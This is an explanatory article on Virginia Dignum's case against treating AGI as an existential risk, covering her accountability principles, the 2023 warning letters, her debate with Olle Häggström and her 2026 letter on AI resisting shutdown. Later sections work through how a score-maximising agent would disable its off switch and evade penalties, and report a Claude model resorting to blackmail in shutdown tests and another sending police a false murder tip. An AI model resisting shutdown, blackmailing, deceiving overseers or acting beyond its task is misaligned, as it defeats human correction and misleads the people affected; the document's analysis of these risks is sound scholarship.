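# Virginia Dignum's objection to treating AGI as an existential risk

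## Dignum's position: people build AI and answer for it

Virginia Dignum is professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University in Sweden and a prominent critic of the idea that advanced AI threatens human survival. She argues that an AI system is an artifact, a thing people make for a purpose, so agency and responsibility stay with the people and institutions that build and deploy it. In her view, warnings about machines taking over misdirect public debate and policy. She does think AI can cause harm. On the first page of the preface to her short textbook *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she notes growing concern about inequality, job losses and warfare, and tells readers to expect disasters.

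Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, although researchers dispute the definition. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The scenario linking these terms is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace the fear of such a takeover to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 imagined machines holding supremacy over the world, and to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that intelligent machines would eventually "take control".

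### A builder of systems

Dignum came to these questions from engineering. She told Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, in a 2026 interview that she studied applied mathematics in Lisbon, moved to the Netherlands in 1987 and took a second master's degree there, in AI. She then worked for a large Dutch insurance company that was introducing expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. In The Good Robot's podcast interview *Virginia Dignum on Engineers, Values and Giving the Public A Voice* (2022), she recalled that some of the changes to people's work were good and some were troubling. This mixture led her to study how AI affects the people around it.

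Dignum received her doctorate from Utrecht University in 2004. Her thesis, according to the wiki biography *Virginia Dignum*, was titled *A Model for Organizational Interaction Based on Agents, Founded in Logic*. In this branch of computer science, an agent is a program that pursues goals and deals with other agents, and researchers use groups of agents to model how an organisation works. That background may help explain why, when she writes about an AI system in her later work, she tends to ask about the organisation that runs it. She later served on the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, according to the Swedish research network ELLIIT, and joined the United Nations' expert body on AI in 2023, according to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *The future of AI*.

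### The house that was already occupied

In 1986, in her first job, Dignum developed an AI system to help plan subsidised housing in Lisbon. The system once recommended a house for a family although other people were already living in it. She told the story in the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Leading the way for ethical AI* and concluded, "The best AI system is only as good as the data it uses."

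A program that matches families to houses needs a list of families, a list of houses and a record of which houses are free. If that record is out of date, the program can assign a family to an occupied house even when its matching rules are sensible and it runs as its developers intended.

Dignum does not say in the interview who noticed the error or who should have, but the likely candidates are all people, and nobody would have thought to hold the program accountable. The clerk who kept the occupancy records could have corrected the entry. The developers, Dignum among them, could have made the program compare those records with a second source, such as rent payments, before recommending anything. An official presumably had to approve the allocation, and could have telephoned or sent someone to look. If none of them caught the error, the family would have discovered it when they arrived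 at the home.

As Dignum tells it, the lesson of 1986 was a fairly narrow one about reliable records. Much later, in print, she developed the broader lesson that people must answer for what a system produces.

### Accountability, responsibility and transparency

Responsible AI is the study and practice of building and using AI so that identifiable people answer for its effects. Dignum's 2019 book introduces the field. She compares an algorithm to a recipe for apple pie. The recipe will never turn itself into a pie, and the result depends as much on the apples and the baker. Similarly, she writes, the algorithm only partly determines what an AI system does. The rest depends on the choice of data, testing, the make-up of the team and decisions about where to use the system.

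The book centres on three principles, accountability, responsibility and transparency, which she abbreviates to ART. She had already proposed them in a conference paper, *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017). *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2017), a journal article from the same year that shares the book's main title, has the clearest short definitions. Yorke-Smith (2020), a computer scientist at Delft who reviewed the book favourably, regretted that it contained no case studies to illustrate the principles. The Lisbon system is small enough to serve as a case study.

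Accountability is the need to explain and justify decisions to the people they affect, and the explanation must follow from how the system reached those decisions. In Lisbon, the housing office should have been able to tell the family which rules and records led the program to pick that address.

Transparency requires being able to describe, inspect and reproduce how a system reaches its decisions, and knowing how people collected and managed its data. With access to the Lisbon system, an outsider who knew only that the answer was wrong could have rerun the match, got the same house, and looked up where the occupancy entry came from and when someone had last updated it.

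Responsibility concerns the people themselves. Dignum asks for a chain that links a system's decisions to the use of data and to the actions of everyone involved. For the housing office, this means establishing in advance who maintains the records, who wrote the matching rules, who signs the allocation and who answers to the family if the allocation goes wrong.

Her position on this last principle hardened between 2017 and 2019. The earlier definition also covered the capability of AI systems to answer for their own decisions and identify errors. When she asked in the 2017 article who would be to blame if a self-driving car hurt a pedestrian, her list ran from the maker of the sensors to the owner and finally the car itself. The book has a similar list for a parole decision, a medical diagnosis or a refused mortgage, which includes the developer, the suppliers of data, the makers of sensors,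 the legislator who permitted the system and the user who accepted its output, but no longer the machine. Responsibility "can never lie with the AI system", she writes, because an artifact is not a responsible actor. She rejects the European Parliament's suggestion of some legal personhood for AI systems for the same reason, noting that the companies and people on whose behalf the systems operate already have it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), a paper on related design questions, presents her principle in this later sense, as developers and organisations taking responsibility for their systems.

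Dignum's argument rests on naming who must answer, and it is weak on this point. She makes clear that some person must answer for the occupied house, but is less clear about which one. She ends her preface by saying that everyone is responsible for responsible AI, and she counts governments, educators and users among those responsible, along with manufacturers. She admits that dividing responsibility among them is not simple. Yorke-Smith noted that the book lacks detail on how people should act in practice, though he thought it unreasonable to expect that of a book about principles.

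Dignum also sorts the work of responsible AI by where the ethics goes. In lecture slides that once more bear the title *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, she distinguishes three kinds:

- Ethics *in* design concerns the development process. The Lisbon team would have asked, before writing any code, whom a wrong allocation would hurt and how the office would learn of it.
- Ethics *by* design means building ethical reasoning into the system's own behaviour. A housing program might weigh one family's need against another's, or hold back a recommendation that could put a tenant out.
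- Ethics *for* design, or for designers, covers the conduct of the professionals, through codes, standards and certification. A certified auditor might have refused to pass a system that nobody had checked against real addresses.

Only ethics by design builds ethics into the machine. People still choose the values, and one of the questions on Dignum's slides is who gets a say in that choice.

### What the 2019 book says about superintelligence

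Dignum says very little about existential risk in her book. She tells readers at the outset that it is about the present, contains no scenarios of doom, and does not focus on superintelligence. In the first chapter, she lists existential risks with killer robots and privacy breaches among the subjects that fill the media and make people wary. She then gives reasons for optimism, such as fewer road deaths and earlier diagnosis of cancer. Superintelligence has its own section only in the final chapter, about three pages in a text of 120. Yorke-Smith summarises her treatment of it as the view that the rise of evil, world-ruling robots is not imminent. That is a judgement about timing, so someone could accept it and still worry about the longer run.

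The book supplies the premises of her objection to existential-risk warnings more than the objection itself. She has since made it in interviews, letters and articles, and most recently at book length in *The AI Paradox* (2026).

### The objection, step by step

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI is an artifact. People make it, for purposes of their own.
2. People choose its data, its goals and its uses.
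3. So people control AI, and they must answer for what it does.
4. So anyone who presents the machine as the source of the danger draws attention away from the people who should answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* separates questions about AI systems as objects, tools that humans make and use, from questions about AI systems as subjects. Dignum considers them objects, however sophisticated they become. Yorke-Smith quotes her as writing that no intelligent artifact deserves to be called "autonomous" in the original philosophical sense.

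In Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026), she supports the second step by listing some of the choices behind any system: which data developers collect, whose interests they put first, which objectives they optimise and which trade-offs they accept. The Lisbon program resulted from such choices, presumably including the choice to trust the occupancy records.

She argues for the third step by contrasting AI with the weather. People can take an umbrella, but they cannot change the weather. She told Carnegie Council that policymakers have come to think of AI in the same way, as something that happens to them and whose consequences they can at best soften. She calls this "completely wrong and false". She argues that people have options because they build AI, and that the first option is not to build it. She has held this view for years. NEXT Conference's *Virginia Dignum*,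 a liveblog of a 2018 talk, reports her saying that AI is not happening to us and that we are making it happen.

The fourth step applies the objection to existential risk. Anthropomorphism is the habit of ascribing human intentions or feelings to something that may lack them. *On Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a commentary on the Pope's encyclical about AI, uses the phrase "anthropomorphisation error" for the belief that AI itself is the danger, when the danger lies in human choices and the lack of democratic control. Carnegie Council's interviewer attributed the phrase to Dignum, and she took it up. The commentary's example is a precision missile guided by algorithms, which is no different in kind from other badly regulated weapons. Both lack human control and political accountability.

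She had described an everyday version of the same error to The Good Robot in 2022. She said people can very easily hand a decision to a system and then hide behind the excuse "sorry, the system says so". The Lisbon official could give the family that excuse. On Dignum's argument, talk of machines seizing power gives companies and governments the same excuse.

This last step needs more support than the others because it is partly a claim about how audiences react. A person could believe that a future system might escape control and, for that reason, hold the company that built it strictly accountable. Dignum's argument depends on the distraction claim, that attention to loss of control reduces attention to the company's responsibility, and there is evidence on this question.

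### Three claims in one word

This argument relies heavily on the word "artifact", which conflates the claims that people made the system, that they are responsible for what it does, and that they can control what it does. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

In the Lisbon case, people had built the program, people were to blame for its bad recommendation, and anyone in the office could overrule it by ignoring a printout. That is perhaps why the example is so persuasive. But people can build a system and be responsible for it without being able to control it. Engineers are responsible for a dam they build, but they can't control the water when it bursts. Dignum accepts something close to this. She writes in the 2019 book that chains of responsibility are necessary even when designers and deployers cannot always anticipate how a system will behave. That is a good reason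 to keep people answerable, but she also concedes that they may be answerable for a system they can't predict, and prediction is a large part of control.

She explains in the same chapter that prediction is harder now than it was in 1986 because machine learning systems act on patterns they have found in data, rather than on instructions programmers wrote for each action. As a remedy, her slides propose monitoring what goes into a system and what comes out, and blocking whatever crosses a limit that people have set. Her take-away message ends with "We set the limits." Monitoring and blocking are enough for a housing program, but with a system much more capable than the people monitoring it, they work only if those people can recognise a harmful output and the system cannot get around the block.

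"Control" here covers both deciding whether to build AI and in what form, and being able to correct or stop a given system once it is running. The weather comparison shows only that people have the first kind of control. Dignum's critics dispute that people will be able to control what a sufficiently capable system does. They can still accept that people build AI and that the builders would be to blame for a catastrophe.

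In her preface and first chapter, Dignum quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning, which she takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Wiener was describing a way people can lose control of something they have made. In the preface, Dignum responds by asking who "we" are and who gets to choose the purpose. Those are fair questions, but answering them would not show whether the machine will do what people meant. Her January 2026 exchange about systems that resist shutdown tests this response.

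## The 2023 extinction warnings and the debate with Olle Häggström

Two open letters brought the idea of AI takeover into mainstream politics in the spring of 2023. In the first, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, called on AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review of academic writing on existential risk from AI, quote the letter's question about whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 30,000 people had signed by September, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023).

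The other letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was published on 30 May. Its single sentence said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no particular policy. The centre wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

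### Governance instead of a pause

Dignum answered the pause letter twice, both times with colleagues. She coordinated the writing of the longer reply, *From fear to action* (Baum, Bryson and colleagues, 2023), which appeared twelve days before the extinction statement. She and her colleagues welcomed the public discussion but wrote that "what is needed is not a pause in development, but governance." They argued that halting new models would do little about the systems people were already using, and that safety rules should not be left to the labs. They pointed to work already under way, such as the European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty.

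The article contains an early version of the distraction claim. It argues that speculation about a catastrophic loss of control "detracts from the very serious problems" that current AI is likely to cause, including propaganda, lost jobs, environmental damage and the concentration of power in a few companies. It also argues that the biggest risk comes from fairly weak AI that people build or use irresponsibly.

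They accepted discussion of the long term, writing that rational debate about AGI, grounded in facts, should be part of politics. They objected mainly to an aura of "mysticism" and a sense that the technology's course is inevitable. In the other, blunter reply, *Why We Shouldn’t Pause Research on AI*, Dignum, Balkenius and colleagues (2023) called for prioritising AI's actual impact "rather than causing alarm about theoretical risks".

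By her 2026 interview with Carnegie Council, Dignum was putting more weight on who is responsible for AI. The claim now has two versions, that warnings about AI takeover may draw attention away from present harms or from the people responsible. Nearly all the available evidence concerns present harms.

### Häggström's case

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, signed the pause letter. He told Analytics India Magazine that he considered the letter a success, even though the labs did not pause, because it had put the risks on the public agenda. In October 2023 he and Dignum debated AI takeover on a panel.

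In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) contrasts AI ethics, which deals mostly with present problems such as bias and privacy, with AI safety, which deals mostly with losing control of very capable systems. He complains that AI ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it. When they do, he writes, their counterarguments "tend to disintegrate upon closer inspection", and he gives his debate with Dignum as a typical example. This is one participant's account, and he does not describe Dignum's arguments in the essay.

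His own case is easier to assess, because he sets it out in three premises.

Premise 1a is that people could build a machine vastly better than any human at the kinds of thinking a takeover would require. Häggström argues that natural selection produced human intelligence through a crude local search, and that it would be bizarre if that search had found the best possible design. Engineers can also use the brain as a template. The argument assumes that intelligence is a matter of processing information. Someone who believes that only living things can be intelligent may reject it, but Häggström considers that belief speculative and harder to hold as AI systems improve.

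Premise 1b is that this could happen fairly soon. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared computing trends with biological benchmarks and got a median estimate of about thirty years, with a very wide spread. By 2024 many forecasts had shrunk to less than ten years. Häggström thinks the ability to do AI research matters most, because systems with that ability could speed up the development of their successors. He was comparing people with GPT-4, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so this premise is stronger now than when he wrote.

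Premise 2 is that unless developers make sure such a machine's goals match human values, it may end up with different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Häggström relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. The usual example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that they confuse facts with values, because a machine could be very clever without sharing the human view of killing. He adds that most goals would give a machine a reason to resist shutdown, but admits that nobody has proved premise 2.

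He also argues that, contrary to a common view, a program producing only text could take over by persuading or deceiving people into acting for it.

Dignum's principle that people build AI and are responsible for it does not contradict any of this. Premise 2 even assumes it, since the trouble begins when developers fail to give a machine the goals they intended. To reject the conclusion, she would have to argue that such machines are impossible or a long way off, or that developers will reliably get the goals right. Yorke-Smith read her 2019 book as saying that world-ruling robots are not imminent, which would challenge premise 1b. But *From fear to action* sets that question aside, stating that the real issue is people's misplaced trust in current systems, not how close AI is to AGI or the damage AGI might do. Häggström's complaint is a fair criticism of that article.

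### When attention is fixed and when it grows

Häggström argues that the dispute about distraction depends mainly on whether the risk is real. He quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". He grants that there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere if she is right, but says it is a mistake to ask AI safety researchers to keep quiet if she is wrong.

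That is true, but a risk can be real and still get too much attention. Baum and colleagues say that other risks are bigger, not that this one is zero. To answer them, Häggström has to show that takeover is likely enough, and near enough, to compete for attention with harms that are already happening.

Whether the warnings do draw attention away from present harms is a separate question, and Häggström describes two possible outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parliament's committees spend 100 hours a year on AI, 20 on existential risk and 80 on present harms. After a widely read warning, existential risk gets 50 hours. If the total stays at 100, present harms lose the 30 hours that existential risk gained. But the warning might also make AI as a whole seem more important. If the committees now spend 160 hours on it, present harms get 110, and both fields gain.

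Present harms gain hours only if the total rises by more than the 30 extra hours that existential risk receives. With a total of 120 hours, present harms would get 70, which is fewer than before. With 160, they would get more hours than before, but their share would still fall from 80 to 69 per cent. Someone counting hours and someone counting shares could therefore disagree about whether the warning had helped.

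### Surveys of the public

Häggström cites two early attempts to find out which of these happened. Grunewald (2023) looked at several indicators of attention to AI ethics around the time of the letters, including Google searches and funding for organisations that work on present harms. By Häggström's account, AI ethics gained substantially over the rest of that year. But GPT-4 came out the same month as the pause letter, and interest in AI generally was rising. The indicators make a large absolute loss unlikely, but they can't show how much AI ethics would have gained without the warnings.

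Friedrich (2023) ran a survey experiment with students. According to the abstract published by BlueDot Impact, students expressed more support for solving problems in AI ethics when the survey made AI safety more salient. Students who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI ethics. This suggests that concern about AI safety adds to concern about AI ethics instead of displacing it, though students filling in a questionnaire are a narrow sample of the public.

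Two years later, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported a much larger test, made up of three experiments with 10,800 participants from an online survey platform. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant saw five headlines with opening lines about existential threats, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. They had registered their hypotheses in advance.

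The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the distraction claim is right, the headlines should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table shows how they changed participants' ratings of those harms. The p-values are adjusted, and a low value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

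| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The fall in perceived impact in May is the only result that fits the distraction claim. It narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

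So reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about bias or job losses, at least right after reading five headlines. Months of news coverage might have a different effect. The experiments also did not test Dignum's later version of the claim. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, from support for AI regulation to belief in conspiracies, but not whom participants would hold responsible when an AI system does harm. Another experiment could show people the same headlines, tell them about a family whom a program had sent to an occupied house, and ask who is responsible.

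### Legislators and their time

Critics of the warnings often worry about their effect on governments. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema, lists regulators first among those who could be distracted by talk of a rogue superintelligence.

Bareis and colleagues argue that such talk has already influenced policy. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, echoed the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later, Bengio became chair of a working group on the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable.

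In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp also point to a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. In 2022 it placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Müller and Spielkamp also give a reason to expect a fixed pool. Some advocates multiply even a small chance of extinction by the vast number of people who might live in the future, and by that calculation extinction outweighs any present harm.

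These examples show that people worried about extinction gained access to lawmakers, but they don't show what the lawmakers would have done otherwise. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 and signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

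Surveys of the public cannot settle whether extinction warnings distract from harms such as bias. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated each risk separately, so they could rate extinction highly without lowering their rating for bias. A committee with 100 hours or a foundation with a fixed budget has to give less to one risk if it gives more to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the survey results weigh against distraction in individuals, but considers the questions about funding, agenda-setting and regulators still open. Committee calendars, staff numbers and grant records would be better evidence, especially from legislatures that took up the warnings to different degrees.

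### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues examine the distraction argument in more detail than its advocates usually do. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They reconstruct the argument as starting from the claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: it brings in hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not yet exist. The next claim is that these effects distract from present harms.

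For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the concern about existential risk. Executives have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, including tobacco and energy, where executives usually played down the risks. Companies also respond to present harms that hurt their brands. Google's chief executive called biased results from the company's image generator "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline.

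They concede there may be some trade-offs. A person worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while a person worried about AI takeover might think that would achieve little. Overall, they find the claims of distraction largely unsupported, which is weaker than finding them false. Much of their evidence that attention to present harms persisted comes from Grunewald's indicators, so the same doubt about cause and effect applies.

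They also discuss what they call the argument from human frailty, which is closer to Dignum's position, though they do not attribute it to her. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only through human failings, such as recklessness, poor foresight or bad regulation. People already have good reason to correct those failings, so there is little need to devote many resources to takeover scenarios.

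Swoboda and colleagues reply that if "human failing" covers every decision that ends in harm, the argument is true of any technology and gives no guidance on what to do. If the term means particular failings, someone has to find out which ones would let a very capable system escape control, and that requires studying takeover scenarios. This is also a problem for Dignum's proposal that people assign responsibilities in advance, because they can't decide who should check what until they know how control might fail.

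## Dignum's 2026 letter on AI systems that resist shutdown

In a Guardian interview published on 30 December 2025, Yoshua Bengio warned against giving AI systems legal rights. He said the most advanced models already show "signs of self-preservation in experimental settings", a remark Landymore also reported in *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*. Bengio argued that if the law gave such systems rights, people might lose the power to shut them down. He compared granting these rights to giving citizenship to hostile extraterrestrials.

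Dignum replied in a letter to the paper in January 2026. She accepted that the possibility of AI systems resisting shutdown deserved careful thought, but objected to treating such behaviour as evidence of consciousness. She wrote that this encourages anthropomorphism and distracts from human decisions about design and governance. Her arguments concerned laptops, corporations, extraterrestrials and the limits of computers.

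She and Bengio agree on more than the exchange suggests. In an article in *Science* with his doctoral student Eric Elmoznino, Bengio had argued that believing AI is conscious is itself a risk, because people who believe it may grant AI systems a right to survive. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, a commentary on that article, quotes its comparison with nuclear disarmament, which is already hard though nobody thinks bombs have rights. So neither Bengio nor Dignum wants people to infer consciousness from a system's resistance to shutdown, or to grant it rights on that basis. They disagree about how much danger remains when the question of consciousness is set aside.

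### The laptop and the off switch

Dignum first argues that many machines act to keep themselves running. A laptop warns its owner when the battery is low, and nobody concludes that the laptop wants to live. This is a good reason not to infer consciousness from self-preservation, but a weaker reason to think self-preservation is harmless, because a laptop differs from the systems Bengio had in mind.

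A laptop has a sensor that measures the battery's charge. The software displays a message when the charge falls to a level some engineer chose, say 10 per cent. At 3 per cent the laptop may save the owner's work and go to sleep. Engineers wrote each of these steps, and the laptop has no other way to respond, so it runs out of power if the owner ignores the message.

A system that plans can compare possible actions and pick the one most likely to achieve its goal. Staying switched on can then become an instrumental goal, which the system pursues only because it helps to achieve another goal. Suppose developers give an AI agent one point for finishing an overnight task and nothing otherwise. The agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing if it stays on, but a 20 per cent chance of being switched off first. Its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If it can disable the switch, its expected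 score rises to 0.9. A system that always picks the highest-scoring plan will therefore disable the switch, whatever the task, and nothing in the calculation involves experience or a wish to live.

The developers could take points away for tampering, but the penalty would have to exceed 0.18, the agent's gain from disabling the switch. If they would catch the tampering only 30 per cent of the time, and the agent could work that out, the penalty would have to exceed 0.6. Dignum is right that the outcome depends on how people design the system, but in this example a good design also depends on how well people can detect what the system does.

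The example assumes an agent that knows about its off switch, can reach it and aims only to maximize its score. Many systems do not fit that description, and an agent with a two-second task has little to gain from resisting. Meditations on Digital Minds cautions against assuming that an agent with a self-preservation goal would make sure nobody could ever turn it off. People also protect themselves, mostly in ways that threaten no one. Much depends on the agent's other goals and its abilities. The argument from instrumental goals gives a reason to expect some pressure against shutdown, but it falls far short of showing that AI takeover will follow.

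Researchers have tested whether models resist shutdown by placing them in invented situations where someone plans to shut them down or replace them. Some models have interfered with the plan, and in one case Anthropic's model Claude resorted to blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says its newer models no longer behave this way.

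If Anthropic is right, Claude may have been reproducing a familiar story more than reasoning from a goal. That supports Dignum's view that people's choices shape what AI does, since the behaviour came from data people had selected and stopped after Anthropic changed the training. But nobody at Anthropic had wanted a model that would blackmail anyone, and the company had to investigate to find the cause.

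In her letter, Dignum also asks how "genuine goals" could arise in a computer. A chess program presumably has none in her sense, yet it defends its king and beats human opponents, even those who deny that it wants to win. Similarly, an agent that disables its off switch is a problem whether or not its goals are genuine. In *Consciousness Is Overrated Anyway (for AI)*, Rieck likewise thinks people can leave consciousness out when they assess AI's dangers.

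The laptop analogy therefore counts against claims about machine minds, but gives little reassurance about AI systems resisting shutdown. Bengio could accept everything Dignum says about the laptop and still repeat his warning. She may not have meant the analogy to reassure anyone, since her letter says people should take AI risks seriously.

### Corporations, extraterrestrials and Turing machines

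Corporations have legal rights without having minds. Dignum uses this to argue that consciousness is irrelevant to legal status, and that the reasons for regulating AI are its effects and the need to hold people accountable. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the law must wait for a theory of consciousness. But it also makes more pressing Bengio's concern that people should be able to shut down a dangerous system quickly, because a parliament could give AI systems rights without evidence that they were conscious. A court can dissolve a corporation, but only after proceedings that may take months.

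Not everyone shares their opposition to such rights. Meditations on Digital Minds supports building fewer agent-like systems but warns that withholding rights has its own risks. Some future systems might be conscious, in which case people could be mistreating them. A system with bad goals might also be less willing to cooperate with people who could switch it off at any time.

Dignum objects to comparing AI with extraterrestrials because extraterrestrials would come from outside human control, while people design, train, deploy and constrain AI. She is repeating her artifact argument, and she concludes too quickly that people can control AI because they build it.

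Tarnoff (2026) makes this objection in *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, a review of Dignum's book *The AI Paradox*. He quotes her claim that "Since we build it, we control and are responsible for its trajectory and choices." Tarnoff replies that people can lose both understanding and control of what they have made. The developers of a large language model (LLM) cannot say precisely why it gave a particular answer, whereas engineers can open up a car and see how it works. He calls an LLM "an alien of human ancestry" because people built it from human writing but it works very differently from a human brain. Tarnoff does not worry about AI killing everyone, so his objection does not depend on believing in AI takeover.

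Finally, Dignum argues that AI systems, like all computers, are Turing machines, and that neither learning nor scale removes their limits. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such machine can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Dignum says that anyone who expects consciousness or self-preservation to emerge from symbol manipulation needs to explain how it could.

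That is a reasonable thing to ask about consciousness, and nobody has a satisfactory answer. Nobody can explain how brains produce experience either, as *Meditations on Digital Minds* points out, and people still sensibly believe that other people and some animals are conscious. In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, a July 2026 essay, Häggström answers a similar argument, that AI is only a collection of simple mathematical operations, by replying that the brain consists of particles, none of which is intelligent. That is a good reply to someone who doubts that simple parts could produce intelligence, but it does not show that a computer could be conscious.

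Self-preservation can already be explained by a planning system favouring the option with the higher number, and even a pocket calculator can work out that 0.9 is more than 0.72. The system needs no more than that sort of comparison to favour disabling its off switch. The limits of Turing machines are more of a problem for the people checking the system. Turing's result implies that no general test can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever disable its own off switch. Engineers can prove such things about particular programs, especially ones they have designed with the proof in mind.

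### What "agent" means in Dignum's field

In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), Virginia Dignum and her Umeå colleague Frank Dignum compare agents of the kind she modelled in her doctoral thesis with the LLM-based agents that companies now sell.

Many of the older agents follow a design called belief–desire–intention. Beliefs are the information the program holds about the world, desires are the outcomes it aims for, and intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing. The paper's example is a program that books flights. Because its goal is explicit, its developers can specify when it should give up, for instance after it has checked every route within a sensible geographical corridor, so that it doesn't book a flight from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome.

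An LLM-based agent usually has no such explicit record of its goals, so observers have to infer them from its behaviour. Dignum and Dignum describe an agent that has to make an appointment with someone, finds that person unavailable, and makes one with someone else. They consider an unwanted action in some sense worse than no action. If an agent stops, the user can sort out the problem immediately, but if it does the wrong thing, other agents may build on the mistake and the user may notice only many steps later. They add that few governance frameworks make clear who is responsible for what an agent does.

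None of this makes an agent a moral agent, someone who can understand reasons for acting and deserve blame for acting badly. The flight program's "intention" is an entry in its memory, and a traveller who ended up in Rome by mistake would complain to the company. *On Magnifica Humanitas*, the commentary that uses the phrase "anthropomorphisation error", denies that AI systems have agency or intentionality at all. It warns against institutions delegating decisions to machines as though the machines were persons. That is compatible with calling the flight program an agent in the technical sense.

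But the argument from instrumental goals depends only on the technical sense. A program could have a belief that someone may switch it off and a desire to finish its task, and from these form an intention to disable the switch. Researchers in Dignum's field have described goals this way for decades without supposing that the programs feel anything.

The paper also contains a better answer to Bengio than the letter does. Dignum and Dignum suggest starting with a traditional agent that gives parts of the task to an LLM and checks the results. Developers could then include an explicit rule that the agent gives up its goal when someone tells it to stop. They would have to be careful about exceptions. Dignum and Dignum argue that a good assistant should know when to question an order, since people sensibly break rules in emergencies, for example by speeding on the way to a hospital. Developers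 probably would not want an agent to question a shutdown order.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned it to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can submit information. Claude wrote that it might know something about the case and recalled seeing "someone matching the description in the area". It left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

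Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The newspaper also reports that the site's records listed the tip as spam and that it never reached the centre that vets such information. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

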